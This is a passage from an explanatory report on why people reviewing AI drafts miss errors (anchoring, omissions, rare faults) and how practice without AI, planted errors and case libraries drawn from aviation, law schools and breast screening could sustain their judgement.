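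A reviewer who means to check every sentence can still go wrong because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a first answer and adjust it too little. For example, a high asking price can raise a buyer's estimate of what something is worth. In a draft, the anchor is the question it answers and the topics it covers. A doctor who starts from a reply about a stomach bug may improve the advice on fluids and add a line about when to call back, without asking whether the child has a stomach bug. The six or more doctors who edited that reply but kept its diagnosis may have been anchored by it, or they may just have corrected the tone and skimmed the rest.

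Reviewers can escape the anchoring effect of an AI draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. To reach that question, the doctor had to go back to the patient's message and think about it afresh rather than polish the sentence about diet.

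Researchers could separate anchoring from inattention by asking some doctors to write down a one-line diagnosis before they see the draft. If anchoring is the problem, these doctors should catch more cases of ketoacidosis but no more misspelled medicines. If they catch more of both, the exercise has probably just made them more attentive.

### Polished sentences and missing facts

Polish is a fair sign of accuracy in human writing, because people find it hard to write clearly about something they don't understand. A junior lawyer who explains clause 9 clearly has probably understood it. A language model writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so reviewers who learned to rely on polish from years of reading human work can no longer infer much from it. Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers, says that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Axios' *AI is still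 getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about everyday use, where people catch absurd errors but miss convincing ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Both results concern the amount and arrangement of information rather than the quality of the prose. At least 13 of Biro's doctors also missed a misspelled medicine name, even though a misspelling makes a draft less polished. A direct test would compare how reviewers judge smooth and clumsy versions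 of the same faulty reply.

Omissions are also difficult because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, and the review *For the record* suggests this may make them particularly hard to find. A reader can see a wrong dose on the page and question it, but the reply about ibuprofen was faulty only because a warning was missing.

Omissions are also common. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study reported omissions in 18% of the draft notes they rated and invented content in 11.5%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Taylor and colleagues defined an omission as information the doctor would have included if she had written the note without AI. To find one, she has to work out what she would have written, which is the work that delegating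 the draft lets her skip.

A second AI offers little protection against omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together the systems caught 93 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how they were set up, but when a fact was missing, the range was only 50% to 63% (guessing would give 50%).

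It is less clear that people have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and infer that the weakness is specific to machines rather than common to all reviewers. Four faulty replies are too few to settle this. The reply about the stomach bug is also hard to classify, because it left out the urgent possibility and gave a wrong explanation instead.

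Fox and colleagues got better results when they had the AI list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of their two methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. A doctor could do something similar by reading the patient's message and listing what a good reply must cover before reading the draft. She would then have "kidneys" on her list, and would be less likely to adopt the draft's interpretation of the question. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, programmers benefited from a similar step when they wrote out their requirements before judging their code.

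### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often the target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

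People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It matters in jobs such as breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it in radiologists and airport security staff too. The effect occurs even when people control how long they look, as radiologists do with a mammogram and reviewers do with a draft.

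People tend to miss rare targets because they demand much stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some studies that found small shifts were never published and that the true effect is somewhat smaller.

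Reviewers may also miss faults because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious won't help if she has stopped paying attention.

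To see what a shift in threshold does when faults are rare, take Reviewer A from the earlier example, who flagged 50% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.645. Suppose she now reads 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are faulty and 980 are sound, and finds false alarms so tiresome that she cuts them to 1%. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives her new hit rate:

z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false-alarm rate)

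Since z(0.01) is about −2.326, the sum is −0.681, and her hit rate falls to about 25%.

| | Flags 5% of sound drafts | Flags 1% of sound drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 33% |
| Share of all drafts judged correctly | 94.1% | 97.5% |

She now lets through 15 faults instead of 10, though she has improved by most everyday measures. She interrupts her colleagues less, her objections are right twice as often, and she judges more drafts correctly. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would judge even more drafts correctly, at 98%.

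The lower threshold catches five more faults but raises 39 more false alarms, about eight per fault. If each false alarm takes two minutes to reread, each extra fault takes about a quarter of an hour to catch. A doctor would gladly spend that time to avoid missing a blood clot, but it would be wasted on finding a clumsy sentence in an internal email.

### What happens when the AI improves

Suppose a reviewer misses 10 of the 20 faults in 1,000 drafts and flags 5% of the sound drafts. A better model then leaves only 5 faults per 1,000 drafts, and she responds by flagging only 1% of the sound ones. She now misses about 4 of the 5 faults. Fewer faults reach readers overall, but any fault that does occur is more likely to reach them. If the new model leaves 13 faults instead of 5, she will miss about 10, as many as before.

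A reviewer can behave like this without being careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should check a draft if she wants to minimise the total time lost, including the time that somebody later spends dealing with missed faults. He assumes that a draft contains at most one fault that matters and that longer checking brings diminishing returns. In his example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that got through takes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, where q is the share of drafts that are faulty, the best checking time is:

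5 × ln(q / 0.0085) minutes

If 10% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes, and she will miss 8.5% of the faults. If 2% are faulty, she should check each one for about 4 minutes, and she will miss 42% of the faults. In both cases, about 8.5 faults per 1,000 drafts get through. On this model, better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the finished work until the AI is so good that she can stop checking.

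To decide how long to check each draft, a reviewer needs to know how often the AI is wrong. If 10% of drafts are faulty but she believes only 1% are, she will check each one for less than a minute and miss about 85% of the faults. She will see that she saves more than 11 minutes per draft, but somebody else will have to deal with the faults she missed.

The prevalence effect may be weaker for drafts than for pictures. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of drafts seldom learn this. Two recent studies they discuss, on road hazards and blood cells, found no clear shift without such feedback. In some classification tasks, people without feedback do the opposite and stretch a category as examples of it become rarer. A lawyer who responded this way would start objecting to trivial flaws as the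 AI got better. But reviewers can also learn that faults are rare from the vendor's advertising or from months of trouble-free drafts, and their expectations may matter more than the feedback.

Field evidence from clinical notes fits the idea that people review better when errors are common, but can't prove it. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Anyone reviewing such notes would expect mistakes, but the mistakes may also have been easier to spot because mangled dictation often makes no sense.

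Expectations are hard to change deliberately. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missing rare targets in visual search, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Their benefit is one argument for planting errors in drafts.

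To test whether reviewers miss more errors in AI drafts when errors are rare, researchers would have to vary how many of the drafts are faulty. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted writing, 639 participants caught 54% of the planted errors, but everyone faced the same 12 errors. Lijo varied the error rate that the reviewer expected, using an AI model to check short AI-drafted briefs against companies' financial filings. When he told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The model was following costs that Lijo had specified in its instructions. A human reviewer might keep checking out of habit or professional duty, or might stop even sooner out of fatigue.

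## Practice without AI

A reviewer can work without AI for part of her week to keep her own standard in use and to get used to applying it before a finished draft suggests an answer. She can occasionally do a whole task unaided, write down her own answer or outline before opening the AI's draft, or predict what the AI will write and then compare. These exercises use different parts of her skill. Most of the evidence about them comes from cockpits and hospitals rather than from offices where people draft.

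### What each exercise keeps in use

A lawyer who writes the bakery's memo from scratch has to work out the question, look for something like clause 9 without being prompted, and notice gaps in her argument. This is close to the thinking that Casner's pilots struggled with once the automation was off. The finished memo also shows what she can do unaided, which her AI-assisted work can't show. But doing a whole task takes the most time, and the cover-letter trials suggest that she may learn little from it unless somebody corrects it.

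Committing to an answer first takes a few minutes and fits into ordinary work. The doctor with the ibuprofen question would write "probably not safe: kidneys, blood-pressure drug" before opening the draft. She would frame the problem herself, but she wouldn't practise working out the details. Similarly, a lawyer can write "check the repair clause" in an outline and miss a conflict with another clause that she might have found by drafting.

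To practise prediction, the doctor would write down what she expects the AI to draft, including its faults. She might write "usual dose, take with food, nothing about kidneys". She could check her prediction against the draft seconds later, without taking up a colleague's time. Over many drafts, she could learn where the AI tends to go wrong and which parts to read most closely. However, she would learn only what the AI does, and would have to relearn some of it whenever the clinic changed models. A lawyer might become very good at predicting that a memo will omit the notice question but gradually stop minding the omission. It therefore seems safer for the doctor to write down her own answer as well as her prediction, and check the points on which the two differ. The case for prediction rests on reasoning, since there seem to be no trials of it as a way of keeping up the skill of judging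 drafts.

### Jobs that already require recent practice

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* provisions require operators of US nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming the job.

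An operator could sit through 56 quiet hours without using much skill, so the regulations also require tests and rehearsals. Operators take an operating test every year and a written examination during each retraining programme, which lasts at most two years. They practise startups, shutdowns and emergencies such as a loss of coolant every year, and other events, including the failure of an automatic control system, every two years. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. Their employer must keep the examination answers and test results until the licence comes up for renewal, so there is a record that can reveal a decline.

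The regulations give senior operators credit for manoeuvres they direct while someone else handles the controls. The equivalent in a law firm would be a partner who talks a junior through a memo instead of writing it. That would be an easy way for partners to stay in practice, but the regulations aren't evidence that directing a task preserves skill as well as doing it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule bars US airline pilots from flying passengers unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, in that type of aircraft or an approved simulator. Regaining a lapsed qualification is harder than keeping it. The pilot must make three more takeoffs and landings observed by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use, and the check pilot can require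 extra manoeuvres.

This rule counts takeoffs and landings rather than time spent flying by hand. In response to a rise in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, encouraged airlines in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) to give pilots more chances to fly manually, in training and during quiet parts of real flights. Airlines did not have to follow this advice.

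The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that automation did the flying 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis backed this up. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed their data on autopilot use. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

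Evaluations didn't necessarily test manual flying. A pilot who examines others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A law firm that encourages its staff to draft unaided "when time allows" can expect similar behavior. It would need to record how often they draft without AI, and to switch the AI off during any test of their unaided drafting.

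A rule the FAA adopted in 2013 required airlines to train pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals, among other manoeuvres, but gave them until 2019 to comply. For everyday flights, regulators still mostly give advice. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA says the FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations, but EASA wants airlines to first assess carefully when this is appropriate.

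EASA's caution makes sense for flights carrying passengers. But a lawyer who drafts a memo without AI puts her client at little extra risk if a colleague reads it before it goes out, so her firm can let her practise on real work.

### Recent practice and long experience

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a test scenario. They picked the pilots at random, which avothe bias of relying on volunteers, who are more likely to be confident pilots. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flight experience, experience on the type of aircraft or time since flight school.

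In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two groups of pilots from a large European airline. They disabled the autopilot shortly before landing and made each pilot finish by hand.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
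| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots who strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

Nine failures are too few to give precise rates, but the captains also deviated from the ideal path more than twice as much overall as the first officers, both vertically and sideways. The captains had over four times as much experience as the first officers but about a fifth as many recent landings.

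The captains and first officers also differed in ways other than recent practice. The captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann's later study partly addressed this by including both captains and first officers from each fleet, and the fleet still mattered most.

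At 3.4 landings a month, the captains averaged about ten in 90 days, roughly three times the American minimum, yet a quarter of them still flew outside the limits. Either three landings is too low a minimum, or counting landings misses what pilots need to practise. A 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study, described in the audit, supports the second possibility. Of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but as a group they fell short of FAA standards when they had only basic instruments. They may have been practising an easier version of the task. A lawyer could make the same mistake if she counts a memo as her own work when an AI suggested the structure and finished half of her sentences.

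### How often to practise

Physical and mental skills may need different practice schedules. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues describe work by Mengelkoch and colleagues in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Casner's group concludes that people need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but need to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them. On that view, a senior lawyer with twenty years of drafting experience would still need to practise drafting regularly.

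Resuscitation training provides some of the best evidence on how often to train, because hospital staff seldom perform chest compressions and a manikin can measure exactly how well they do them. *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (Anderson et al., 2019) randomly assigned people to short practice sessions every one, three, six or twelve months, and compared how many in each group could perform excellent compressions after a year.

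| Interval between sessions | People who completed the trial | Performed excellently after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 58% |
| 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| 6 months | 47 | 21% |
| 12 months | 48 | 15% |

Going from yearly to quarterly sessions made a modest difference, and going from quarterly to monthly more than doubled the share who did well. But the people who trained monthly also practised far more in total, so the trial can't separate the effect of spacing from the effect of the amount of practice. Only 26 people completed the monthly schedule. If the less committed participants dropped out, the 58% is too high. The dropouts may also mean that busy staff won't keep up a demanding programme.

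A law firm can't simply copy the monthly interval. Chest compressions are the same short physical routine every time, and the manikin shows at once whether they are deep enough, whereas each memo poses a new problem and the feedback depends on a colleague's opinion. But hospital staff may go months without touching a patient in cardiac arrest, while a lawyer who reviews AI drafts thinks about legal problems every day. She might need less practice than the trial suggests because of this daily contact, or more because the task is varied.

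The variety of practice probably matters as well as its frequency. The audit summarises a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots faced emergencies presented either predictably, as is common in training, or less predictably. The researchers found that responses practised in training might not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, a lawyer who wrote one lease memo a month might stay good at lease memos but not at most other work.

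Professionals may not need to practise on complete tasks. Gan and Gan argue that simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises could replace routine production. They cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. They add that someone would have to check, task by task, whether such exercises cover the same range of cases as routine work.

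### Committing before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have more directly tested having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, although mostly with short answers rather than long drafts. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, which predates ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping an ingredient. Some participants saw an AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make a decision before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer.

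Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though they still sometimes did. This result combines all the forcing designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. People disliked being slowed down, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so a firm might find that the staff who most need the exercise benefit least from it.

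A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They also found its advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This looks more like a reluctance to accept the AI's advice than a better ability to tell when it was right. The radiologists may have stuck to their own first answer instead of the AI's.

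Committing first didn't make the radiologists take longer. But ticking off findings on an X-ray is quicker than outlining a legal memo, so committing first would probably take a lawyer a few extra minutes per draft.

In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, which is more recent and closer to delegated drafting, the programmers wrote down requirements rather than guessing at the finished code. This may be a better way to commit. A reviewer who writes "the bakery can't withhold rent" has a position to defend. If she instead lists the questions a sound memo must answer, such as whether the lease forbids deductions and whether the landlord had written notice, she can check the draft against them without having taken a side. No published experiment has compared the two approaches.

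Her list can only help with what is on it. A doctor could use it to see that a reply ignores the kidneys, but she would still have to read the reply closely to notice a wrong dose in its fourth paragraph.

### Who requires work without AI

Law schools have done the most to require practice without AI. In 2026–27, the University of Chicago Law School is piloting rules for its first-year core courses that ban laptops, tablets and phones in class, with a few exceptions such as designated note-takers and students with disabilities. Students also take exams in class without internet access or electronic files. The school reasons that students are least able to judge AI output in their first year, which is similar to Cline's bootstrapping argument. According to TaxProf Blog's *Chicago Law Bans Laptops in 1L Classes to Address AI* (2026), individual teachers often impose such limits, but a school-wide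 policy for first-year courses appears to be unique so far.

In Chicago's first-year writing course, however, students write without AI throughout the year but also use it for research, revision and preparing oral arguments, and they review both their writing and their use of AI with an instructor. Many of the trials of AI and learning lacked this combination of unaided work and correction. Older students must discuss their main research paper in person with the supervising professor once they have a complete draft. A student who let AI do the thinking would have trouble explaining why the paper rejects the obvious counterargument. In elective courses, the bans on devices and on internet access in exams are only defaults.

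Berkeley has gone further in restricting AI in graded work. LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) reports that a policy that took effect this summer forbids students to use AI for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing" such work. They may use it in research only to identify sources, which they must then verify. The University of Georgia School of Law bars AI from assignments unless a student has explicit authorisation, but it also requires all students entering from autumn 2026 to complete a course in technological competence.

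The University of Texas law school has so far relied on persuasion. Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026) describes a June memo in which Dean Robert Chesney told staff they should emphasise the value of students doing the hard work themselves first. He also told them to emphasise Socratic questioning, in which a teacher presses a student to explain and defend an answer aloud. He called class time "the sole context" in which a professor can be sure that a student is learning without AI.

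Chesney's remark shows a weakness in any ban that covers work done at home. Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School told Bloomberg Law that no school has found a way to get the risk of cheating close to zero without measures such as keystroke logging, which schools have shown little interest in. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot, a third of the participants used AI after being told not to, even though no grade was at stake. Chicago's offline examinations are easier to enforce than Berkeley's ban on AI in outlining, but an examination of a few hours can't teach a student to sustain an argument over several weeks. Chicago gives this as a reason for keeping its long research papers.

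The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a May 2026 *Nature Medicine* article, led by Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, which recommends that medical trainees first build competence without AI, then learn how sceptical to be of it, and only then use it under supervision. The researchers acknowledge that there is no direct evidence from medical training, and rely on learning theory and early studies in other fields. For experienced staff, Ehsan and colleagues propose that hospitals watch for early signs of fading skill and set up routines for recovering it. They developed this framework with the cancer specialists they studied, but it remains a proposal.

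The Next Web reports that Gartner, a research company, predicts half of all organisations will require "AI-free" skills assessments through 2026. That forecast is about testing people, not giving them time to practise. A test at the job interview can show whether an applicant ever formed a standard for judging work, but it doesn't help her keep that standard over the next ten years. The law schools' rules stop applying to her when she graduates.

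### An illustrative week for one reviewer

The following schedule is an illustration, and no trial has tested it. It is for an experienced lawyer who works 40 hours a week and reviews about 25 AI-drafted memos and letters.

| Day | Practice | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Write one short memo with the AI switched off and send it to a colleague for correction | 90 min |
| Tuesday | Before opening two of the day's AI drafts, write down the points each must cover | 10 min |
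| Wednesday | Do the same for two more drafts, and predict what the AI will write in one of them | 15 min |
| Thursday | Do the same for two more drafts, without the prediction | 10 min |
| Friday | Go through the colleague's corrections and the week's lists | 30 min |

This adds up to 2 hours and 35 minutes, about 6.5% of her week, plus the colleague's time.

Each Monday, she chooses a real question small enough to finish, varying the subject from week to week. She does her own research, because writing the memo from an AI's summary of the law would skip the part of the work she most needs to practise. The colleague should mark what she left out as well as what she got wrong.

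For the lists, she takes the first two drafts that arrive after lunch, so she can't pick the subjects she knows best. Suppose one of them is the memo for the bakery. She reads the client's email and the lease, then writes: "Does the lease forbid deductions? Who has to repair the roof? Did the bakery report the leak in writing? Could the landlord end the lease?" The AI's draft covers the repairs and the written notice but omits deductions, so she goes back to clause 9. It also includes the bakery's possible claim for damaged stock, which she hadn't thought of. She notes both differences.

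By Friday she has six lists to review. The points she listed and the AI missed show her what to watch for in its drafts. The sound points the AI raised and she missed are more useful as a check on herself. She would learn very little from one week's lists, but in a 13-week quarter she would have 78 lists and 13 corrected memos. If the AI raises more and more points she would once have listed herself, she may be losing the habit of looking for them, although she should first consider whether her cases have become harder or the AI has improved.

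The weekly memo is a guess at how much practice she needs. If her colleague's corrections are no heavier at the end of the quarter than at the start, she could try writing a memo every two weeks and see whether the corrections get heavier. She also records any Monday she misses because of a deadline, so that she and the firm know how much practice she had. After a month away, she could adapt the airline rule by writing a harder first memo, on an unfamiliar subject, and having a senior colleague check it before she goes back to approving drafts alone.

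## Case libraries and planted errors

A lawyer who writes a memo each week can see what she leaves out of her own work, but not how many faults she lets through in an AI's drafts, because nobody knows how many those drafts contained. To find out, someone has to give her drafts whose faults they already know. A case library is a collection of such drafts, along with sound ones. A firm can use it to test or train reviewers, and can also plant known errors in the drafts they review during ordinary work.

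Breast screening has long used such libraries. People who read screening mammograms, like reviewers of AI drafts, judge something they did not make, find nothing wrong most of the time and seldom hear promptly about a miss. According to *Look how far we have come*, an article about Australia's training programme, ordinary audits can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader. The UK introduced PERFORMS, a scheme of test sets, in 1991, and all its screening readers must now take part. Australia followed with BREAST in 2011. In both schemes, readers typically work through 60 cases, about a third of them cancers, and then see how they did on each.

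### What a library needs to contain

A library that concentrates on faults may teach little more than suspicion. Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms through training*, gave 25 radiologists in Vietnam a set in which most of the cancers were star-shaped masses, a type that Vietnamese radiologists often missed. The radiologists got feedback and then read a different set. The share of cancers they caught rose by 11.4%, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell by 18.5%. Their AUC, which measures discrimination, fell by 5.4%. The training set did include 38 healthy cases, but the researchers had not chosen them to teach anyone what a harmless image looks like. (The second set was also harder and there was no comparison group, so the training may not explain the whole drop.)

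PERFORMS tried the opposite in October 2021, with an optional case set designed to teach readers which features do not need further investigation. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 317 readers' results in the rounds before and after the set, and found that they recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. This could mean better judgement or just a higher threshold for recall.

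The most useful sound sample is probably nearly identical to a faulty one. The reply about ibuprofen is dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys but could be sound for a healthy 30-year-old. If a library pairs the same reply with each patient's record, reviewers can't tell from the wording which case is faulty, so they have to judge whether the draft is right for the person who will rely on it.

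Someone other than the reviewers' own teachers has to establish which drafts are faulty. Trieu and colleagues used cancers that a laboratory had confirmed, and healthy cases that were still clear after two years. Drafts can rarely be checked so conclusively. Planting errors helps with the faulty drafts, since an editor who deletes the kidney warning from a good reply knows what is wrong with it. But she still needs experts to confirm that the original reply was good, and experts can be mistaken. AuntMinnieEurope's *Self-tested QA could become routine for Dutch breast imagers* describes a Dutch trial of test sets in which several readers gave the highest suspicion rating to some mammograms that the expert panel had called normal or benign.

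At least two experts should therefore judge each draft before seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, the draft may be more useful for discussion than for scoring. But throwing out every disputed draft leaves only clear cases, which makes the test easier than the job.

Obvious faults do little to separate good reviewers from poor ones. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, tested 83 American radiologists on sets of about 110 mammograms. Each set contained either 15 or 30 cancers, and some sets had cancers that were harder to see. When the cancers were few and difficult, the radiologists who caught more of the findings that experts would have followed up also tended to catch more cancers at work, with a correlation of 0.46. In the sets with 30 cancers, the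 correlation was close to zero. The 0.46 is a rough estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.69), but it supports filling a library with the faults that reviewers actually miss, which for AI drafts means including plenty of omissions.

Reviewers also need to find out soon whether they were right, and why. *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* (Geller, Bogart and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial completed by 102 radiologists. One group worked alone through a DVD of 40 cases chosen to cover the kinds of finding that participants had missed or misread on an earlier test. After each answer, the program showed them whether they were right, marked anything important on the image and explained it. Another group discussed the same cases with experts at a one-day seminar, and a third got neither.

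On a new test, usually three to nine months later, the DVD group had improved somewhat more than the comparison group at catching findings that experts would have followed up, without significantly more false alarms. The difference in improvement was only just statistically significant. The seminar group did not improve significantly more than the comparison group at catching these findings, and it raised more false alarms. Both formats gave feedback on every case, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the speed of the feedback. The comparison group also improved, perhaps because its members received a report on their first test.

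Finally, a case library becomes a worse test of judgement as people come to remember its cases. A doctor who remembers that the knee-pain message was the one with the kidney problem will get it right next year whether or not her judgement has improved. Changing the surface details won't help if she still remembers the problem, so a library also needs new problems. BREAST releases new sets every year, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of radiologists using it at work and in workshops.

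### Whether the results carry over to real work

PERFORMS scores only weakly predict real screening performance. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between results on the test sets and in actual screening was 0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for recall rates. Detection scores on the test therefore account for about 3% of the variation in how many cancers readers find at work.

Part of the problem is that luck strongly affects the records of real work. Readers in England found about 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a reader who screened 4,500 women over three years would find about 35, and luck alone would typically move that number up or down by about six. Even a perfect test could not predict it closely. The test was better at identifying a weak group of readers. The 56 who had scored unusually badly on at least one set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with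 7.9 for the others. Over 5,000 women, that is a difference of three or four cancers.

This is enough to justify offering someone help, but it is a poor basis for deciding who may practise. The Dutch researchers quoted in AuntMinnieEurope declined to set a pass mark because they didn't know how test scores related to screening. They also thought a realistic set would need thousands of cases.

Evidence that training with test sets improves real work is weaker still. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers. Their median detection rate was 55.2 cancers per 10,000 women in the two years before they first took a BREAST test set and 61.6 in the two years after, a rise that narrowly missed statistical significance. Twenty-eight improved and 13 got worse. The readers who improved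 had started with lower rates than those who got worse, which is what regression to the mean would produce.

The readers who improved also seem to have been more inclined to suspect cancer, rather than better at telling it from healthy cases. On the test sets, they typically caught 92.5% of the cancers and cleared 66.5% of the healthy cases, while the others caught 85% and cleared 83%. These figures give a d′ of roughly 1.9 for the first group and 2.0 for the second. Qenam and colleagues likewise found no relation between a reader's AUC on the test and the change in her detection rate.

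An earlier study by the same research group compared readers who took test sets with readers who never had. Over time, both groups recalled fewer women, but only the test-takers found more cancers. Nobody assigned them to take the tests, so they may have been keener to improve in the first place. One of the researchers is on the board of a company that provides medical imaging education, though Qenam and colleagues say the company played no part in their study.

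Radiology Business' *Additional training helps radiologists interpret screening mammograms* reports a review of 18 studies of extra training, including test sets and other methods. Every study that measured the share of cancers caught on a test found an improvement. In actual screening, researchers most often reported the recall rate, which improved in 83% of the studies that measured it. Recall rates are available quickly, but it takes years to learn which cancers a reader missed.

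### Learning from many short examples

A test set takes about two hours and is given once or twice a year. The psychologist Philip Kellman and the medical educator Sally Krasne have instead developed computer modules that show learners a rapid series of short examples. They hope to speed up the kind of perceptual learning that chick-sexers get from handling thousands of chicks.

*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* describes how one of these modules works. The learner sees an image of tissue and classifies it as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality. The program selects the next image based on her speed, her accuracy and how long ago she last saw each category. At least three other images come between two from the same category, so she can't just repeat her last answer. Once she has identified a category correctly and quickly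 three times in a row, the program stops showing it and concentrates on the ones she still confuses.

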